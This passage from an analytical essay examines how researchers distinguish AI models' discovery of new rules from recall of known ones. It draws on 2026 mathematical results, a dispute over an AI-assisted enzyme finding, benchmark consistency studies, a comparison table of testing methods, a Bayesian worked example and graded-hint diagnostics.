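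Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds if not thousands of published results rest on the hypothesis. A model that relied on recall therefore had little reason to expect a refutation, unless its prompt asked for one.

People produced simpler proofs within days. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary one of 18 pages. According to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, they describe the main ideas as their own and ChatGPT as invaluable in exploring them. These later proofs don't show that the original problem was easy, because it helped everyone a lot to know which way the answer went and to have a working proof to study.

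The discovery is also purely theoretical. Dias and Lima calculate that, for puzzles with at most a few rules per switch, OpenAI's sharpest proof guarantees no saving over trying every setting in any puzzle small enough to write down.

### Old ideas in new places

Old results are easiest to separate from new ones in the problem of finding the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Seven are enough. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four are too few by finding a set of 1,581 points that cannot be coloured this way with four. OpenAI's model has now ruled out five, so at least six are needed.

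Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, expected OpenAI's proof to be a clever search for a larger set of points, but it took a quite different approach. Mathematicians had already studied "measurable" colourings, in which each colour covers a region with a well-defined area, and Kenneth Falconer had shown that these need at least five colours. OpenAI's proof shows that if any five-colouring existed, a weak kind of measurable five-colouring would exist too, and then shows that this weak kind cannot exist. The new step was using measurable colourings to reach a conclusion about all colourings.

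Earlier, in May 2026, an OpenAI model also combined ideas to disprove a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant field, and mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks. Xie found the same pattern repeatedly in the October release. For example, a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points helped settle a question about an algebraic object called Thompson's group.

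A sceptic can call this prior matching on a large scale. The model has read far more mathematics than any person, so it has more methods to try, and some of them fit. Xie also lists "rediscovery without citation" among the recurring patterns, so a device that looks original may have an uncited source. Some of the devices seem new, but Xie found no new foundational theory among the 38 problems.

But people can know a method without thinking to use it. Most people who had just read the fortress story didn't think of using it on the radiation problem until they got a hint. Specialists had known about measurable colourings for decades without finding the step that ruled out five colours. A model that finds such a connection and proves that it holds has worked out a method that nobody had ready, which meets the definition of fluid reasoning even if every part of the method was familiar. Under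 Chollet's definition, the model would still get less credit than a person who made the same discovery knowing far less mathematics.

### The enzyme dispute: new to whom?

In mathematics, people can at least agree on which problems were open. It can be much harder to establish what a solver had already seen in biology, as one dispute shows. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes.

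Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. CNN reported that the team had shared that work with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). Mestre didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than Anthropic had suggested.

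Anthropic responded that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The New York Times, 2026).

If both statements are accurate, the agents could not have got the finding from the Copenhagen conversations, either through training or through the biology team. A researcher's general knowledge of where to look could still have shaped the instructions, as in Mestre's explanation. The agents may also have made the discovery independently, which is plausible when two groups search similar data for similar things.

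The two sides are partly arguing about different questions. If the Copenhagen team was first, the finding wasn't new to science, but it could still have been new to Claude. A result can also be the first in the world even though a person supplied the crucial idea. If Anthropic published the agents' instructions and the full record of the search, outsiders could see where the idea first appeared. OpenAI has released abridged reasoning traces for some of its mathematical results, which allow a limited check of this kind.

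### Successes without a rate

One proof shows that a model can make a discovery, but not how often it succeeds. When OpenAI announced ten earlier solutions by its model Astra, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. He didn't say how many in the remark, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

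The October release allows a rough estimate of the model's success rate. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, says that the model solved under 10% of the problems it was given. It solved 372, so OpenAI must have tried more than 3,700. A success rate of nearly one in ten would be extraordinary for problems that had defeated specialists, but the rate depends on which problems OpenAI chose. It would be higher for neglected questions and lower for famous ones, so it can't serve as a general measure of how often a model discovers something.

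A model can also do well in mathematics and badly on puzzle tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved long-standing mathematical problems when it did badly on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, in a harness that discarded its reasoning. A low puzzle score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't discover anything. A proof is also weak evidence of how well a model will handle unfamiliar games, because mathematics has a vast literature and answers that the model can check, the two conditions under which Chollet and colleagues expect AI to work reliably.

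### Questions that people find easy

The October release contained both discoveries and elementary mistakes. Huxiu reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and corrected 14 others. Gasarch noticed that a paper with a Lean-checked proof misquoted the best earlier result on the problem it addressed.

Kelly and colleagues at Google studied such lapses in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The best five of 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. When the researchers gave credit only for consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the same five averaged 86%. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure the best a model can do without showing how badly it can do.

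Random slips could produce a gap of this size. A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time would get five in a row right on

0.97⁵ ≈ 86%

of questions. If the models had always failed the same few questions, their consistent score would have stayed close to their score on a single try. They must therefore have failed many questions that they could sometimes answer, or failed on the variants, as models do with altered riddles. Random slips would point to unreliability, while repeated failure on variants would suggest that the model depended on a familiar wording.

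The exam and the mathematical results have opposite selection biases. OpenAI published the problems its model had solved, whereas Kelly and colleagues built their questions from known failures. Models probably make fewer mistakes on easy questions chosen at random than on these.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026) suggests that this weakness isn't just a product of how Kelly and colleagues chose their questions. Its designers collected 2,876 visual questions, on tasks ranging from reading text to following moving objects, and aimed to confirm, without regard to how models performed, that people could solve them. Models still showed consistent weaknesses.

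A model that misreads a picture will usually answer wrongly however well it reasons, as happened when researchers presented the ConceptARC puzzles as images. Most of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam* are therefore weak evidence of whether models can work out new rules. The mistakes on written questions are more relevant, and extra reasoning helped much more with them than with the visual ones. When a model corrects a mistake by thinking for longer, it already had the ability to answer but didn't use it the first time.

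## Comparing the cases: which tests separate discovery from recall

A solver can reach the right answer by discovering a rule or by recalling one. Researchers have tried to tell these apart in seven main ways, and each misses different cases.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered twins of known puzzles | Whether memory of a famous puzzle overrides the question as written | Whether a model that fails could solve the same problem in unfamiliar wording | Low, but someone must check that each twin has only one sensible answer |
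| Changed encodings | Whether a score depends on a familiar way of writing the puzzles | Whether a drop comes from losing familiar symbols or from struggling to read new ones | Very low, since a program can swap the symbols |
| Stated rules | Whether right answers come with unintended rules | Whether the stated rule produced the answer | Moderate, since people must judge each rule |
| Several uses of one rule | Whether the solver can reuse a rule | Whether a failure is a slip or a gap in understanding | High, since every puzzle needs programs that create and check examples |
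| Newly written puzzles | Whether the solver succeeds without a stored answer | Whether it already knew that type of rule | High and recurring, since published puzzles stop being new |
| Replays of actions | When the solver seems to form, test or drop a theory | Whether the theory came from a similar game | High, since the records are long |
| Open problems | Whether the solver can find an answer nobody had | How often it succeeds, unless the developer publishes its failures too | Very high, since experts must check the results |

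Two tests are more informative together if they can mislead for different reasons. GPT-5.2's score fell when punctuation marks replaced the digits in ARC puzzles, but the marks may have been harder to read. Altered riddles use ordinary words, so hard-to-read symbols can't explain failures on them, although a model may treat the change as a typing error. If a model did badly on both tests, dependence on familiar material could explain both results, while hard-to-read symbols and assumed typing errors could each explain only one.

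Stated rules are more informative alongside a record of what the solver did. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a study of rule learning in text games, compared how well players stated the rules with how efficiently they played. The correlation was 0.85 for people and 0.54 for models, so stated rules were a poorer guide to play for models. According to the study, some models may also have succeeded by retrieving examples they had seen, without working out a rule.

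Testing a rule across several uses takes many repeated trials. *PotARCin* gave GPT-5.4 ten new sets of questions on each of 20 puzzles it had already passed, and the model failed at least one set on 15 of those puzzles. Making new puzzles also takes work. For each of its 50 puzzles, the team wrote programs to create and check examples, and had someone inspect at least 50 of the generated examples.

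Puzzles that hobbyists write for one another are a cheaper source. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 23,777 dated puzzles from the website Puzzling Stack Exchange. Of these, 254 were posted in May and June 2026, after the training data of six of the nine tested models ended. A lower score on the newer puzzles could mean that the models had relied on having seen the older ones, but Sharma and colleagues note that the newer puzzles may also be harder.

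Developers' own test suites seldom address whether models discover rules or recall them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) examined 37 tests that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had reported for three of their models. ARC-AGI-2 was the only one that clearly required the solver to adapt to unfamiliar rules, although a language model classified the tests.

### How far one result should move a belief

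Suppose an examiner thinks a solver is equally likely to recall answers or discover them, and gives the solver a well-known puzzle and an altered version of it. In this invented example, a solver that recalls has a 90% chance of solving the well-known puzzle and a 20% chance of solving the altered one, while a solver that discovers has chances of 80% and 75%.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

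odds of discovery afterwards = odds before × (chance of the result under discovery ÷ chance under recall)

| Result | Chance under recall | Chance under discovery | Ratio | Belief in discovery, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the standard puzzle | 90% | 80% | 0.89 | 47% |
| Fails the standard puzzle | 10% | 20% | 2.00 | 67% |
| Solves the twin | 20% | 75% | 3.75 | 79% |
| Fails the twin | 80% | 25% | 0.31 | 24% |

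Solving the standard puzzle barely changes the examiner's view. It is slight evidence of recall, because in this example memory is the more reliable way to solve a famous puzzle. The twin is much more informative because the two solvers have very different chances of solving it.

The conclusion also depends on the examiner's initial estimate. A sceptic who gave discovery only a 10% chance would raise that to 29% after one solved twin. If the solver gets four out of five twins right, the ratios multiply to about 62, which raises the first examiner's estimate from 50% to 98% and the sceptic's from 10% to 87%. This calculation assumes that the five results are independent. Five versions of the same riddle with the same change would provide little more evidence than one.

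The result also depends heavily on the assumed chances. Suppose a solver that works by discovery often mistakes the alteration for a typing error and so solves only 40% of the twins. A failure then lowers the first examiner's belief from 50% to 43%, instead of to 24%. A badly written twin causes the opposite problem, because a solver looking for the old trick may find another acceptable answer. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but while marking they found that some altered riddles also had a valid inventive answer.

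Researchers can estimate some of these chances instead of guessing them. They can put the same logic in an unfamiliar setting, as Malek and colleagues did with their unpuzzles, and measure how often a model solves it when the problem doesn't resemble a famous puzzle.

### A graded series of hints

Altered twins help explain successes, but examiners also need to know why a solver fails. Experiments on people often use hints to find out. *Gifted and Average-Ability Children's Potential for Solving Analogy Items* describes "dynamic testing", which measures what a child can do alone and with help. In one version, the examiner gives graduated prompts and sees how much help the child needs. The approach draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that a child's unaided level doesn't always show the child's potential.

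An examiner could do the same with a model. Imagine a grid puzzle with several shapes and one coloured cell in the corner. The rule is to keep the shape that has a hole and paint it the colour of the corner cell. The hints build on one another:

| Level | Hint for this puzzle | Obstacle it removes |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | – | – |
| Pointer to the relevant part | "Look at the corner cell." | The solver overlooked a clue |
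| Removal of a false assumption | "The sizes of the shapes don't matter." | The solver kept following a misleading idea |
| Name of the schema | "This is a colour-key puzzle." | The solver knew a suitable method but didn't think of it |
| Full rule | "Keep the shape with a hole and paint it the colour of the corner cell." | The solver had no suitable method |

Now suppose that two models each try 100 puzzles, with hints written for each one. The figures are invented:

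| Help given | Solved by Model A | Solved by Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Pointer | 45 | 45 |
| False assumption also removed | 50 | 50 |
| Schema also named | 85 | 55 |
| Full rule | 95 | 75 |

An ordinary test would rank the models equally, but they fail for different reasons. Naming the schema lets Model A solve 35 more puzzles, so it had the right methods but failed to retrieve them. The same hint lets Model B solve only five more. Giving Model B the full rule then lets it solve another 20, which suggests that it lacked a schema for those puzzles but could follow the rule once given it. Model B fails the last 25 puzzles even with the rule because it has trouble applying it, while Model A has that trouble with only five.

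These readings need three checks. A name such as "colour-key puzzle" may give a model new information, so the examiner should first test whether the model can solve a simple example of each schema. Models also sometimes succeed on a second try by luck. Another attempt with no hint, or with an irrelevant one of the same length, would show how much of each gain is due to luck. Each attempt should start in a fresh conversation, since a model may repeat a mistake that is still in the conversation.

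The hints explain only the failures. They don't show whether the models discovered or recalled the rules of the 40 puzzles they solved without hints. To find out, the examiner would still need altered versions of those puzzles or new puzzles.

### What published tests with hints have found

Gick and Holyoak's comparison of people with and without a hint has a direct counterpart in AI research. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes giving GPT-3 the radiation problem alone. The model suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumour and did not propose converging rays. When it was also given the story of the general, it could explain how the two situations matched.

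Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, gave GPT-4 and 199 business students two stories followed by a business problem. One story described the converging rays. The matching problem concerned a factory that had to split its supplies among several routes because neither road nor rail could carry them all. GPT-4 solved this problem in 1 of 15 runs without a hint, and in all 15 when told that one of the stories could help. The students' success rate rose only from 6.3% to 8.7%.

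GPT-4 could evidently apply the idea but, much like Model A, didn't use it without a hint. As in Gick and Holyoak's experiments, though, the hint made retrieval unusually easy because it left only two stories to choose from. GPT-4's account of its own method didn't help either, since in 29 of 30 runs after the hint it reported using the irrelevant story. These results describe GPT-4 as of September 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

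Retrieval failures remain common in newer models, at least for facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the missing name or date. They tested recall by asking about the fact in different wordings and in both directions, such as which club a band first played at and which band first played at that club.

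Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. If models store and recall methods the way they do facts, many puzzle failures could also be failures to recall a stored method. Nobody has shown this, and recall of a method is harder to test because the solver has to adapt the method as well as remember it.

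The rebus experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closest to the full series of hints. It first added a description of the picture, then the type of solution. With both hints, the three models still failed 26, 34 and 47 of the 100 puzzles. Guo and colleagues didn't add a full explanation as a last step, so we can't tell whether the models lacked a method for those puzzles or misapplied one.

In *Puzzling-Bench*, 40 of the 255 puzzles in the main test came with hints from their human authors. When Sharma and colleagues removed the hints, GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 21 to 17 correct out of 38 usable answers, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 20 to 14 out of 40. Most of the loss was on puzzles with two or more hints.

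Some of that loss may be due to chance. On the puzzles without hints, where nothing had changed between the two runs, 9 to 13 answers switched in each direction. At that rate, about two answers in a set of 40 would switch in each direction. The hints also weren't graded by type, so the drop doesn't show what the models had been missing.

Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, gave seven models a hint for each of 478 difficult brainteasers. Scores changed by −2 to +5.6 percentage points. The researchers also report that models could solve some of the hardest problems when given a summary of the solution's steps. A single hint may therefore not have addressed the obstacle in many puzzles, even when the model could carry out the solution.

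A larger body of work varies the amount of help but not its kind. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) showed models a growing share of a worked solution. On a set of school mathematics problems, models in one family scored close to zero until their training used about 10²² calculations. When shown half the words of the solution, models trained with about a thousandth as many calculations scored above 7%.

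More help raised scores smoothly, and stronger models generally stayed ahead at every level. A formula in which extra help has the same effect as a larger model fit the results fairly well. Under that formula, two models with the same unhinted score would gain equally from every hint, which is a reason to doubt the invented example of models A and B. But the researchers fitted the formula separately to each family of similarly trained models, which probably have similar weaknesses. Models A and B are more likely to come from different families, and their difference appears only when the hints differ in kind.

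Even in this study, the benefit depended on which part of the solution a model saw. Words scattered throughout the solution helped steadily more as their number grew, while the opening part helped little until most of the solution was visible. *Hint Tuning* (2026) found that for 68% to 75% of its problems, showing a model more of a line of reasoning didn't consistently improve its chances of success, and sometimes lowered them. An examiner should therefore test each level of help several times and not assume that success at one level guarantees success at the next.

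Researchers who train models already use hints much like the ones proposed here. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes giving a model up to four hints on hard problems: the core concept, a strategy, a formula and the first step. The developers recorded the lowest level that worked. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) uses five levels of hints, from feedback on a failed attempt to a paraphrase of the whole solution. Both projects used the hints to get correct solutions for training, but the same records could help diagnose a model's failures. *H²R* (2026) compares eight models under different hints, but its hints are solutions to smaller questions that lead up to the main one, so they don't separate retrieving a method from applying it.

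### Is the difference only one of degree?

All of these comparisons depend on a distinction between discovery and recall that a critic can reasonably deny. People who apply the general's story to the radiation problem recall a plan but still have to adapt it. OpenAI's proof about colouring the plane built on colourings that mathematicians already knew. ARC is designed for solvers that already have some core knowledge, and a solver that knew nothing couldn't begin.

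Recall nearly always involves some adjustment. Even someone who recognises a riddle has to match it to slightly different wording. The critic can conclude that every solver recombines what it knows, that no point on the scale separates recall from reasoning, and that the two solvers in the belief example don't exist.

Most of this is right, and it counts against any test that claims to sort models into those that reason and those that don't. But a difference of degree can still be large, and researchers can measure it. The belief example works for mixed solvers too. If a model solves 53% of the altered twins, then on the assumed chances of 20% and 75% it behaves like a solver that discovers on

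(53 − 20) ÷ (75 − 20) = 60%

of the puzzles and recalls on the rest.

Researchers can also measure how much information a solver has to add to what it knows. Nguyen and Trinh's puzzle generator combines 127 familiar parts into 129,600 rules. A solver that knows the parts but none of the combinations needs about 17 yes-or-no answers' worth of information to identify the right rule, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072. If it has stored the 1,024 most common combinations and the puzzle uses one of them, it needs only ten answers' worth. If it recognises the exact rule, it needs almost none.

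Hints can be measured on the same scale. The generator has 50 ways to select an object, so a hint that names the right one supplies between five and six of the 17 answers. The smallest hint that lets a model succeed therefore roughly measures how much the model couldn't work out on its own.

This measure depends on which parts the examiner counts as familiar, and companies rarely disclose enough about their training data to settle that. It also doesn't work for a puzzle whose solution needs a part that isn't on the list, the kind of puzzle where restructuring matters most.

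An examiner can partly avoid this problem by changing a familiar puzzle in stages: first the colours, then the shapes, then the combination of operations, and finally one of the operations. Suppose two models both solve 95% of the original puzzles, but at the last stage one solves 70% and the other 10%. The first model is much better at adapting what it has learned to unfamiliar puzzles, whether or not that counts as reasoning.
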